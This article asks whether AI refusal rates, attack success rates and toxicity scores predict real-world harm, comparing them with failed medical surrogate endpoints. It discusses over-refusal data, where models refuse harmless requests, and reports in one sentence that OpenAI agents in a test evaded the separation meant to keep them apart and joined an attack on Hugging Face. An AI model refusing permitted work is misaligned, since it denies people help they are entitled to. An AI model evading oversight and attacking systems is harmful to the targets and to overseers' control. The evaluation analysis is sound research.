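# Validating refusal and toxicity metrics as surrogates for reduced real-world harm

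## What refusal rates, toxicity scores and surrogate endpoints are

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test each model for safety before release and publish some of the results. Many of these results are refusal rates, the share of test requests that a model declines to fulfil. Others are toxicity scores, a classifier's estimates of how rude, hateful or threatening a text is. Readers often infer from better results that a model does less harm to people, which may or may not be true. Medicine has decades of practice in checking inferences of this kind. Doctors and regulators often judge a drug by a laboratory value or a physical sign, called a surrogate endpoint, because deaths and illnesses take too long to count.

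### From a harmful request to a percentage

A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model refuses, out of a set it ought to refuse, such as requests for help with building a weapon. Testers send each request to the model, and a scorer sorts the answers. The simplest scorer is a list of stock phrases ("I can't help with that") that mark an answer as a refusal. Others are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to separate safe text from unsafe. Many testers now use a second language model as a judge and give it a written rubric. If the judge grades on a scale, someone also has to choose the threshold above which an answer counts as harmful. "Scorer" here means the judge, rubric and threshold together.

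Researchers who attack models on purpose, a practice known as red teaming, usually report an attack success rate instead. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on making one type of text generator safer, writes it as an average:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f(c_i, y_i)$$

Here M is the number of requests, c is a request and y is the model's answer to c. The function f equals 1 if the scorer judges the answer a harmful success and 0 otherwise. For example, 40 successes in 1,000 requests give an attack success rate of 4%.

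The attack success rate equals 100% minus the refusal rate only when the scorer looks for refusals and nothing else. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, when asked for fake news, wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false. A scorer that searches for refusal phrases counts this answer as a successful attack because it contains none, though a human reader may well decide that it could not plausibly hurt anyone.

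Attack success rates can vary widely with the choice of scorer. Wan and colleagues ran eight scorers on the same 520 answers from Llama-3, an openly downloadable model from Meta, and got rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. The first author's own labels gave 5.0%. The rate also depends on the threshold for harm. With one judge that graded harm from 1 to 5, it was 4.6% when grades of 3 or more counted as successful attacks and 1.3% when only the top grade did. Yet of the 76 red-teaming papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harmful output, and 23 gave none.

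"Success" can also mean different things for different harms. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of prompts that get round a model's refusals, notes that help with a dangerous activity may need to be correct and usable to matter, whereas a harassing message may do harm simply by existing. The rubric in *HarmBench* (2024), a test suite for refusals, rejects vague answers but accepts code with errors if it is a clear attempt to comply, so an answer can count as a success and still be useless to a criminal.

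Models can also refuse requests that are safe to answer, a drawback developers track as over-refusal. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) describe a user who wanted help setting up a website for debatable content, with a focus on freedom of speech. A small version of Llama-3 refused. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 openly available models and measured how often each refused harmless prompts and how often it produced unsafe content in reply to toxic ones. The two rates were practically uncorrelated (−0.032), so a model that refuses often may be refusing the wrong requests. Airavata-7B, for example, refused 40.70% of the harmless requests in one test and still complied harmfully with 11.70% of the toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B scored below 1% on both.

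Developers now tend to publish results for both harmful and harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is the safety document issued with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. It reports a harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests to which the answer did not facilitate the harm, so safe redirections count as well as refusals. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% as a bare model and 99.53% on the claude.ai website, which adds a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) to each conversation. On harmless requests about sensitive subjects, the bare model refused none and the website version refused 0.34%.

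Anthropic grades these answers conservatively, and its grades can differ from the harm an answer causes. In a test about illegal drugs, the model declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's evaluation flagged many answers of this type for their procedural detail, even though many of them actively discouraged drug use. Someone who follows safer-injection advice may come to less harm than someone who gets a flat refusal, or may be more inclined to inject. Scores based only on the text can't show which happens, because that depends on what people do after reading it.

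### From a sentence to a toxicity score

For most of the past decade, the standard tool for measuring toxicity was Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered since 2017. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one so rude or unreasonable that it will probably drive somebody out of the conversation. Jigsaw trained a classifier on a large set of comments labelled by human annotators. The service gives each short text a score between 0 and 1. To grade a language model, researchers use the service to score its outputs and count how many exceed a threshold they choose.

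Fortune (2017) reported that Jigsaw's classifier, then in its first year, gave the harmless sentence "I am a man" a very low toxicity score but gave the equally harmless "I am a gay black woman" a score of 87%. According to a person familiar with Jigsaw, phrases like the second had appeared in the classifier's training data mostly in comments that also contained swear words. Jigsaw has since retrained the classifier, so these scores are out of date, but they show that a toxicity score measures how closely a text resembles other texts that annotators disliked.

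Jigsaw normalised Perspective API's toxicity scores against an artificial dataset, half toxic and half not. A score of 87% does not mean an 87% chance that somebody gets hurt. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) explains that the score also does not correspond to how common toxic text is, how severe it is, or how many annotators would agree. The service takes no account of who is speaking to whom, so the same insult gets the same score whether it comes from an old friend or a stalker.

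Hartmann and colleagues surveyed the literature and found 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models. Two of the best-known test suites also rely on it. The service will stop after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and nobody will then be able to rerun tests that depend on it on new models.

### Surrogate endpoints and harm outcomes

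The outcomes that matter in a drug trial are how patients feel, how well they function and whether they survive. A surrogate endpoint is a measure that researchers use in place of these outcomes because it is quicker, cheaper or easier to observe. Blood pressure, for example, is a surrogate for stroke. High blood pressure raises the risk of stroke, and a nurse can measure it in a minute, whereas strokes are rare in any one year. If one patient in a hundred has a stroke each year, a trial with 200 patients would see about two strokes in its first year, too few to tell whether the drug had prevented any. The same trial could detect a fall in average blood pressure within weeks.

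In AI safety, the corresponding term is the harm outcome, meaning the injury, loss or distress to people that a safety measure should reduce. The reasons for using a substitute are much the same. Testers can score thousands of answers in a day, whereas deaths that follow a chatbot conversation are rare relative to the number of conversations, and the facts may take months to come out. The victim of a fraudulent letter may never learn that a model wrote it. For the gravest dangers, an outcome trial would be unethical, just as it would be unethical to expose volunteers to anthrax to test a vaccine, so researchers measure antibodies in their blood instead.

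Correlation alone does not make a good surrogate. People with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes, but a doctor choosing a drug needs to know that the drug's effect on blood pressure predicts its effect on strokes. A drug might lower blood pressure but damage the body in another way, and some treatments have improved a surrogate while leaving patients no better off, or worse. Similarly, an AI safeguard could raise the refusal rate without making the people it is supposed to protect any better off.

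| | Drug trial | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A blood-pressure drug | A new model, or a safeguard such as a filter or a system prompt |
| Comparison | A placebo or an older drug | The previous model, or the same model without the safeguard |
| Patient | The person who takes the drug | A user, or a person whom a user affects |
| Surrogate | Blood pressure | Refusal rate, attack success rate or toxicity score |
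| Outcome | Stroke | Injury, loss or distress |

The analogy with drug trials is imperfect in several ways. A drug stays chemically the same throughout a trial, while AI developers replace their models every few months and sometimes every few weeks. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, 2026, and by the end of the month had added appendices on two more models and a line of agents. The tests change too. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets have changed. Both the treatment and the surrogate might be out of use before a two-year study of harm was complete. Researchers can therefore hope to validate only a type of score for a type of safeguard, with some argument for why the result applies to the next model.

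Unlike arteries treated with a drug, users can also deliberately adapt to get around a safeguard. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer of mental-health tests who said the work felt like "playing catch up" with online communities that keep finding new ways to evade safeguards. A user who meets a refusal can rephrase the request, switch to another model or use a search engine.

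A drug trial follows the people who take the drug, but the target of a chatbot-assisted scam or harassment campaign may never have used a chatbot, and no list of such targets exists. This is a particular problem for experiments, because a company can randomly assign its users to a stricter or looser model but cannot assign their victims.

The most troublesome difference is that developers train on the score, or on something very close to it. Drug companies also select compounds for their effect on blood pressure, but they cannot alter the patient to get a better reading. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests from an attacking program that it had not used to generate training data. This was a sensible precaution, since a model may learn to handle one attacker's style and little else. Toxicity research has often lacked such a precaution. Hartmann and colleagues describe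 how researchers used Perspective to filter a model's training text and then to grade the model's output. Any kind of abuse that Perspective fails to recognise stays in the training text and is also missed in the grading.

### How developers use the scores

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The main evidence is a safe completion rate, the share of test conversations in which the model's response and actions stayed within OpenAI's own safety policies. The conversations represent challenging examples from real use, and OpenAI built the set around cases where its existing models were not yet responding ideally. The card also says that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

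Choosing cases this way favours any new model. A model that was different from its predecessors but no safer would probably beat them on a test made from their failures, much as patients selected for one high reading tend to have a lower one at the next visit. Astra's improvement is unlikely to be entirely an artefact, since it also did better than earlier models against attacking programs quite unlike those in its training. But the size of the gain on such a test is hard to interpret even as a measure of the model's behaviour, let alone of harm.

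In a separate account of the model, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. The share of requests that got past the model's refusals therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, nearly a fivefold drop. How much computer break-ins would fall, if at all, depends on how many people try, what OpenAI's other safeguards would have caught anyway, and whether the same help is available elsewhere. OpenAI says "safer" and does not claim a fivefold drop in break-ins, but readers are apt to infer one.

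The habit extends beyond safety. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief mostly about claims of ability, observes that people now treat scores on benchmarks (standardised tests) as a proxy for real-world usefulness, often without sufficient evidence that the proxy holds.

Some of the people who build safety benchmarks share the doubt. Li and colleagues interviewed five of them, from universities and industry, between November 2025 and January 2026. One, with more than ten years in evaluation, said it was generally unclear what a safety benchmark result means. He thought a bad score had no clear consequence and a good one mainly let a company say "oh, my product is okay". Another, who had often found the benchmarks "quite lacking", worried that they could give developers "a false sense" of safety. A third had published a benchmark and never found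 out whether anyone used it.

The interviewees who worked in industry did not use published benchmarks for the safety evaluations that informed real decisions. They relied on red teaming, user logs and user feedback, which companies seldom share with outsiders. Five people, recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts and social media, cannot show how common these views are. Still, benchmark builders have reason to think well of benchmarks, so their scepticism deserves some weight. Their accounts also suggest that companies hold the evidence closest to actual harm, the records of what users did and what happened afterwards.

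It is still an open question whether a new model or safeguard that improves these scores also reduces real-world harm, and by how much. Few people dispute that the scores measure something, or that a model that provides weapon designs on request is worse than one that doesn't.

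## How surrogate endpoints have misled medicine

Large medical trials have recorded both a surrogate and the outcome it stood for. In three of the best known, the treatment improved the surrogate (irregular heartbeats, cholesterol or blood sugar), but more patients died in the treated group than in the comparison group. Experts had good reasons for trusting all three surrogates.

### Irregular heartbeats

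People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that begin in the wrong part of the heart. Many patients hardly notice them, but people who have more of them are more likely to die. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (DeMets and Friedman) reports a fourfold difference in death rates. By the 1980s doctors had two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed the extra beats very effectively, and many believed the drugs must also save lives. Regulators had approved them for serious rhythm disorders, but doctors also gave them to patients with mild ones. Hundreds of thousands of patients a year received such drugs outside their approved use, according to *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020).

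Some indirect evidence supported the practice. Trials had shown that beta blockers, an older type of heart drug that also acts against irregular rhythms, reduce deaths. But *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary from the trial's sponsor, notes that it was unclear whether they did so by suppressing those rhythms.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored CAST to find out. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and the newer moricizine. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80% could continue. The researchers then randomly gave some of them the drug that had suppressed their extra beats and the others a placebo. The trial therefore compared only patients in whom a drug had already improved the surrogate as doctors wanted.

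The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months, during which 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos. The risk of death was 2.5 times as high with the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5, roughly the range of values compatible with the data), or about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. Most of the excess deaths came from disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

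The researchers kept testing moricizine, which suppressed extra heartbeats less effectively and had looked slightly beneficial until then. They also added a placebo group to the initial two-week trial period. In those two weeks, 17 patients on moricizine died suddenly, compared with 3 on placebo, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial too.

Confidence in the surrogate influenced how people looked for harm. CAST's designers planned a statistical test that could detect only a benefit, partly because they doubted that any safety board would let a trial run long enough to prove harm. Before the first patient enrolled, the trial's own safety board insisted on a warning threshold for harm. When the board first reviewed the results, in September 1988, it saw 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other, with the groups identified only by code. It decided the numbers were too small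 to act on and did not ask which group was taking the drugs.

An earlier warning had gone unheeded. Sensible Medicine, a medical newsletter, describes a small 1980 trial of lorcainide, a similar drug. Lorcainide suppressed irregular heart rhythms well, but 9 of 48 treated patients died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. Dr Hampton, one of the researchers, later wrote that the difference "did not worry us particularly", because small trials often gave confusing results and the overall death rate was about what the team had expected.

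### Cholesterol

The case for torcetrapib looked stronger because it rested on genetics and animal experiments as well as correlation. People with more HDL ("good") cholesterol tend to have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL and into other particles, including LDL, the "bad" kind. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019) describes a 1990 report by researchers in Japan on people born without working CETP, who had very high HDL and somewhat low LDL. Blocking the protein in rabbits raised their HDL and reduced disease in their arteries.

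However, a 2000 study of about 10,000 Danes found that two common variants of the CETP gene were associated with differences in HDL but not in heart disease.

The ILLUMINATE trial of torcetrapib enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All of them took atorvastatin, a statin (the standard type of drug for lowering LDL), and half also took torcetrapib. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield et al., 2007) reports that after a year, HDL had risen by 72.1% in the torcetrapib group and LDL had fallen by 24.9%. Both changes looked favorable, but 93 patients in the torcetrapib group died, compared with 59 in the group taking atorvastatin alone. The hazard ratio, which is roughly the ratio of the two death rates, was 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19). Heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events rose by about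 25%, and the trial ended early.

Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt. Further analysis did not support the rise in blood pressure as the cause of the deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more were less likely to die. Barter and colleagues could not rule out that blocking CETP is itself harmful.

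Three other drugs that block CETP reached large outcome trials. Armitage and colleagues review all four:

| Drug | Patients | HDL cholesterol | LDL or related cholesterol | Major cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | Up 72% | LDL down 25% | Up about 25%, and more deaths |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | Up about 25% | No change | No significant difference (8.3% against 8.0%) |
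| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | Up 132% | LDL down 37% | No significant difference (12.9% against 12.8%) |
| Anacetrapib | About 30,000 | Doubled | Non-HDL cholesterol down 17 mg/dl | Down 9% over four years |

All four drugs raised HDL, but only one reduced cardiovascular events. The size of the increase didn't predict benefit either, since evacetrapib raised HDL by a very large amount and had no benefit. The review *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that side effects can't fully explain torcetrapib's failure, because they would have had to cancel a large expected benefit as well as add deaths. Dalcetrapib's failure supports this argument, since the drug hardly affected blood pressure.

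Evacetrapib is puzzling because it lowered LDL, a much better surrogate than HDL, yet did not reduce cardiovascular events. Armitage and colleagues suspect that the laboratory method exaggerated the fall in LDL and that the true figure was nearer 19% than 37%. Even with the smaller fall, experience with statins suggested that events should have dropped by about 9%. The 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio (0.92 to 1.11) narrowly excludes a drop of that size.

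### Blood sugar

Doctors track diabetes with glycated haemoglobin, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Each extra percentage point is associated with an 18% higher risk of cardiovascular events and a 12% to 14% higher risk of death, after adjustment for other risk factors. Guidelines recommended near-normal levels for some patients even before the ACCORD trial tested this approach. An ACCORD investigator recalls in *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm?* that most people expected intensive treatment to bring a modest benefit or, at worst, no benefit.

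*Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial that randomly assigned 10,251 patients with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease to a glycated haemoglobin target of either below 6.0% or between 7.0% and 7.9%. After a year, the median level was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group. After an average of three and a half years, 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group (hazard ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46), or one extra death for every 95 patients treated intensively. The researchers moved everyone in the intensive group to standard treatment 17 months before the trial was due to end.

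Patients whose blood sugar was lowered intensively had fewer non-fatal heart attacks than patients given standard treatment (3.6% compared with 4.6%), but more of them died from cardiovascular causes (2.6% compared with 1.8%). A surrogate can evidently predict a treatment's effect on one outcome correctly while failing to predict its effect on a more important one.

The investigators found no clear explanation for the deaths. Patients in the intensive group took more drugs, gained more weight, and needed medical help for low blood sugar about three times as often, but none of these differences accounted for the deaths in the analyses available at the time.

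ACCORD's result is less secure than CAST's. Its confidence interval only just excludes no effect, and two other large trials of intensive treatment found no significant difference in deaths. ADVANCE, with 11,140 patients, had a hazard ratio of 0.93. The other trial, in US military veterans, had a ratio of 1.07, according to *Glucose control and vascular complications in veterans with type 2 diabetes*. Chance may well have exaggerated the harm in ACCORD. Still, doctors had hoped, based on the surrogate, that the lower target would save lives, and none of the three trials showed that it did over the period studied.

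ACCORD compared a moderate reduction in glycated hemoglobin with an aggressive one, and only the aggressive one looked harmful. Both groups began with a median of 8.1%, and levels fell in both, so the trial does not show that treating diabetes is dangerous.

There had been a warning here too. In a 1970s trial, patients who took the glucose-lowering drug tolbutamide had cardiovascular events and deaths at about twice the rate of patients on placebo. So in all three cases, there was evidence against the surrogate, or against a drug that improved it, before the big trial began. Such warnings are easier to recognize in hindsight, since small studies produce many false alarms. But even a noisy direct measurement of deaths deserved more attention than it got.

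### Why a better surrogate can leave patients worse off

In *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996), Fleming and DeMets describe four ways a surrogate can fail even when it is measured correctly. All four could apply to refusal rates and toxicity scores.

Sometimes the surrogate is not on the causal path to the outcome. Smokers often have yellow fingers and often get lung cancer, but bleaching their fingers would not prevent the cancer. Extra heartbeats may be a sign of a badly damaged heart rather than the cause of death. The ACCORD investigator mentions the same doubt about high blood sugar, which may only accompany obesity, high blood pressure and unhealthy cholesterol. In AI, a model could get a better toxicity score by learning to stop swearing, but this would not reduce harm if the harm came from bad advice or manipulation in polite language.

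A surrogate can also mislead when a disease has several causes and the treatment acts only on the one the surrogate measures. Heart attacks depend on cholesterol, but also on blood pressure, smoking, clotting and other factors. A drug that acts only on cholesterol may prevent some heart attacks, but fewer than a doctor would expect from comparing healthy people with sick ones, who usually differ in several of these factors. One hypothesis about refusals is that a model that declines to write fraudulent emails would barely reduce fraud, because most fraudsters could use templates, other models or their own words.

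In other cases the treatment works in a way that the surrogate misses. DeMets and colleagues give the example of checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. These drugs often have important long-term effects that short-term tumour shrinkage doesn't capture well, so a useful treatment can look useless. Hypothetically, a model that learned to respond to suicidal users with more warmth and better practical help could prevent deaths without any change in its refusal rate.

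Finally, a treatment may have harmful effects unrelated to the surrogate. Torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone is a likely example, though it may not explain the deaths. The sudden deaths in the first two weeks on moricizine also suggest that the drug was directly dangerous. One hypothesis is that stricter refusals would drive some distressed or determined users to forums that offer worse advice and no encouragement to seek help. If the harm outweighs the benefit, the outcome gets worse even though the surrogate improves, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

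These mechanisms can operate together, and knowing about them doesn't let anyone predict which will matter. Researchers had no settled explanation for the deaths in any of the three trials when they published the results. After torcetrapib, researchers sensibly checked for effects on blood pressure and aldosterone in early studies of anacetrapib. Evacetrapib passed similar checks but did not prevent heart attacks. Reasoning about mechanisms can rule out a known danger, but only a trial that counts outcomes can find an unknown one or show that a treatment helps.

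### Surrogates that earned trust

Some surrogates have held up well. DeMets and colleagues describe two requirements for a valid surrogate. It has to correlate strongly with the outcome, and the treatment's effect on it has to capture the treatment's whole net effect on the outcome, including any harm. The second requirement is much harder to establish. They recommend thoroughly understanding how the disease and the treatment work, and comparing many completed trials to see whether the effects on the surrogate match the effects on patients.

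Researchers have validated blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint for drugs that treat high blood pressure by comparing it with outcomes such as strokes across many trials. Doctors can therefore be fairly confident that a new drug of an established type will prevent strokes if it lowers blood pressure, though an unexpected side effect could still offset the benefit.

Colon cancer offers a narrower example. After surgery, many patients receive chemotherapy based on a drug called 5-fluorouracil. Trials of these treatments can measure "death or cancer recurrence" instead of survival alone, which gives an answer sooner. Researchers accepted this surrogate after comparing the two measures across completed trials of this type of chemotherapy. The surrogate is also close to the outcome, since it includes death and recurrence is often the cause of death.

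LDL cholesterol earned its reputation in much the same way, mainly through statins. Large trials followed patients long enough to count heart attacks as well as measure cholesterol, and larger reductions in LDL went with larger reductions in heart attacks. Armitage and colleagues could therefore work out what evacetrapib ought to have achieved. The disappointing result is instructive because a relationship established with one class of drug poorly predicted the effect of a drug from another class.

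DeMets and colleagues state as a general rule that validation applies to a particular drug or class of drugs, and may not extend even to another drug in the same class if the new one has different side effects. The four CETP drugs support this. Validation for chemotherapy does not automatically carry over to checkpoint inhibitors either, because they attack tumours in a different way. DeMets and colleagues cite a review by Ritchie and colleagues of 24 randomised trials of checkpoint inhibitors, in which the correlation between a drug's effect on tumour shrinkage and its effect on survival was 0.57 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89). The correlation was 0.42 for the time patients lived without their cancer getting worse, which many people would expect to be a better guide. These surrogates give some information about survival, but far too little to replace it.

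Bad trial results can also be applied too broadly. The recent review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that this happened with CAST. The trial studied people who had survived a heart attack, and its finding justified a warning for those with weakened hearts. Doctors then avoided flecainide in patients with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence that it harmed them. If the review is right, some patients have missed out on a useful drug because of a bad result in a different group.

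We also can't use CAST, ILLUMINATE and ACCORD to estimate how often surrogates fail in general, because these trials are famous for their shocking results, and surrogates that predict the right answer rarely get case studies. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main measure, depending on the disease and how a surrogate is defined. Many of these trials are probably right about whether the treatment helps or harms. But trials that rely on a surrogate are usually smaller and shorter than trials that count deaths, so they are also less likely to detect that a treatment is killing people.

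Patients who volunteer for such trials may not realise this. Manyara and colleagues looked for a good example of a trial report that described telling participants about the use of a surrogate. They searched published reports and asked colleagues but found none, so they adapted a passage from a trial's protocol.

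## Stating the claim and tracing the path from score to harm

CAST tested whether particular drugs reduced deaths in a particular group of heart attack survivors, so its results could prove doctors wrong. A statement like "our new model is safer" is much harder to prove wrong. It doesn't specify who is safer, from what, or compared with what, so a company could keep making it whatever happened to its users.

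### A claim that could turn out to be false

Medical researchers have met this problem often enough to develop a remedy. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) compares vague research questions to the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, where a computer answers "42" and nobody knows what the question was. A researcher who studies "the association between treatment and outcome" may get a precise answer, such as a hazard ratio of 0.73, and still be unable to tell a doctor what to do.

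They advise describing the randomised trial that would settle the question, even if nobody intends to run it. The description has to cover who could enter the trial, which treatments the researchers would compare, how they would assign people to them, what outcome they would count, and when they would start and stop counting. It also has to name the causal contrast, which is the comparison of outcomes they would calculate at the end. For a claim about a surrogate, the description also has to specify the score, including its test set and scorer.

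"Safer" can mean that a score improved or that harm fell. Here are both claims, with invented numbers, for an imaginary chatbot company whose users sometimes ask about illegal drugs.

| Part of the claim | Claim about the score | Claim about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The new model | The new model, with a fixed system prompt and fixed filters |
| Comparison | The old model | The old model, with the same prompt and filters |
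| People | None (the test uses 1,000 written requests) | Adults who ask the chatbot about taking illegal drugs |
| Measure | Refusal rate, according to a named scorer | Share who need hospital treatment for an overdose |
| Period | The day of the test | 90 days from the first such question |
| Size of effect | A rise from 80% to 95% | A fall of at least 10% |

The company can check the claim about the score in an afternoon, but validating the score as a surrogate for harm means finding out whether a rise in the refusal rate predicts a fall in overdoses.

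A score with "harm" in its name is easy to confuse with a measure of real-world harm. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, defines expected harm as the share of requests a model complies with, multiplied by a severity rating for the resulting text. The calculation includes no people and no estimate of how often anyone makes such requests.

Each part of the claim about harm needs to be specified in detail. Hernán and colleagues point out that naming the diabetes drug semaglutide does not fully describe a treatment. Researchers also need to specify the dose, when doctors may adjust it, and when a patient should stop or switch. Similarly, a model's name is not a full description, because behaviour also depends on the system prompt, the filters and the rules for suspending accounts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026)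 recommends fixing the model version for the length of a study and treating the result as information about that configuration rather than about AI in general.

The claim needs to state a minimum benefit because no study can rule out a very small one. Without that minimum, a promise that the model "reduces overdoses" is almost impossible to refute. The minimum also determines how many people a trial needs. If 1 user in 1,000 would normally need hospital treatment within the 90 days, a trial would need about 1.5 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall. The largest chatbot companies have enough users, but they would also need to link conversations to hospital records.

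The contrast matters because people do not always stick with the treatment they are assigned. Hernán and colleagues distinguish the effect of assigning people to a treatment from the effect it would have if everybody followed it. A chatbot user who meets a refusal and moves to a rival service is like a patient who stops taking the tablets. The effect of assignment includes whatever happens to that user on the rival service. A company deciding whether to release a stricter model needs to know the effect of assignment, since it cannot stop people from leaving, but its logs cover only the people who stay. If the heaviest drug users leave first, the stricter model will seem to have made its users healthier.

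### The path from a question to an injury

Once the claim is clear, the next step is to write down how a change in the score could change the outcome. Safety engineers do this routinely. They define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains in applying their methods to AI. One of their tools is the bow-tie diagram, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes in a survey of techniques. The diagram shows the critical event in the middle, its causes and the barriers that might prevent it on the left, and its consequences and the barriers that might limit the damage on the right.

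For the imaginary drug users, the path might run as follows:

1. Someone asks the chatbot how much of a drug to take.
2. The model answers or refuses.
3. The person believes the answer and acts on it.
4. Other barriers hold or fail. A friend may step in, or an ambulance may arrive in time.
5. The person comes through unharmed, suffers an injury or dies.

A refusal rate measures step 2, using testers' requests in place of the real ones in step 1. A toxicity score also measures step 2, though it is more relevant to abuse than to advice about drugs. Even an abusive message does harm only if a user sends it, the platform's moderators miss it and the target sees it. Neither metric covers anything after step 2, so improving either may prevent few injuries if people seldom act on bad answers or if other barriers usually prevent the harm.

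Over-refusal also enters at step 2. Al Hasan and Biswas sort answers into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance, and whether a refusal is the best of the three depends on the question. Someone who is refused an answer about whether two drugs are dangerous together may take both. If the refusal rate is measured only on harmful requests, a model that refuses everything scores 100%, and the metric does not capture this harm.

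Displacement starts after a refusal and rejoins the path at step 3. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 people who get a dose from the model go on to overdose, compared with 15 in every 1,000 who get one from an internet forum, and that people who can't find a dose anywhere don't take the drug. If the model answers all 1,000 people, 10 of them overdose. If it refuses them all and half go to the forum, the expected number is 7.5, so refusing prevents a quarter of the overdoses. But if 800 go to the forum, the expected number is 12, which is two more than if the model had answered. The refusal rate is 100% in both cases. With these made-up numbers, refusing reduces overdoses only if fewer than two thirds of the people go to the forum.

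The same reasoning applies to people who intend to hurt others. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want safety researchers to measure uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with an AI model than with the other resources available. They propose a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

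Uplift is how well people do a task with the model, divided by how well others do it with only web search and other ordinary tools. A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing on that task, so a refusal wouldn't hinder a determined criminal. A ratio of 5 means people perform five times as well with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues note that red-teaming reports rarely include a comparison group without the model, so readers can't tell how much a successful attack would have added. Uplift is closer to harm than a refusal rate is, but it still measures what people can do in a study rather than what they go on to do.

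Some harm shows up in neither score. A model can give wrong medical advice, in a kind tone, to someone who asked a harmless question. It can also do damage that no user requested. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test that should have kept them apart, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

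Researchers may have good evidence for each step and still lack evidence for the whole path. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that separate studies can use the same phrase for different things. For example, one team might show that a model refuses 95% of "drug questions", and another that people who get answers to "drug questions" have more overdoses. If the first team's questions were about manufacturing and the second team's were about doses, the two results together don't show that the refusals reduce overdoses. Reynolds would check whether the end of one study matches the start of the next in system, people, conditions, outcome and period.

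Companies that sell legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) based on how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

### How much of the path benchmarks cover

Most safety benchmarks cover only a little of this path. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 (81%) test only known risks that their designers had defined in advance, such as toxicity or a fixed list of jailbreaks. It also found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of answers that pass or fail, which counts an answer that might embarrass somebody the same as one that might get somebody killed. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their grades. In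 143 benchmarks (68%), each test is a single question and answer.

Yu and colleagues call their counts indicative because sorting benchmarks into categories takes judgement. Their search also included tests of bias and privacy, so the percentages do not describe refusal and toxicity tests alone. The gaps are so large that neither limitation affects the overall finding much.

### Adding exposure to a refusal rate

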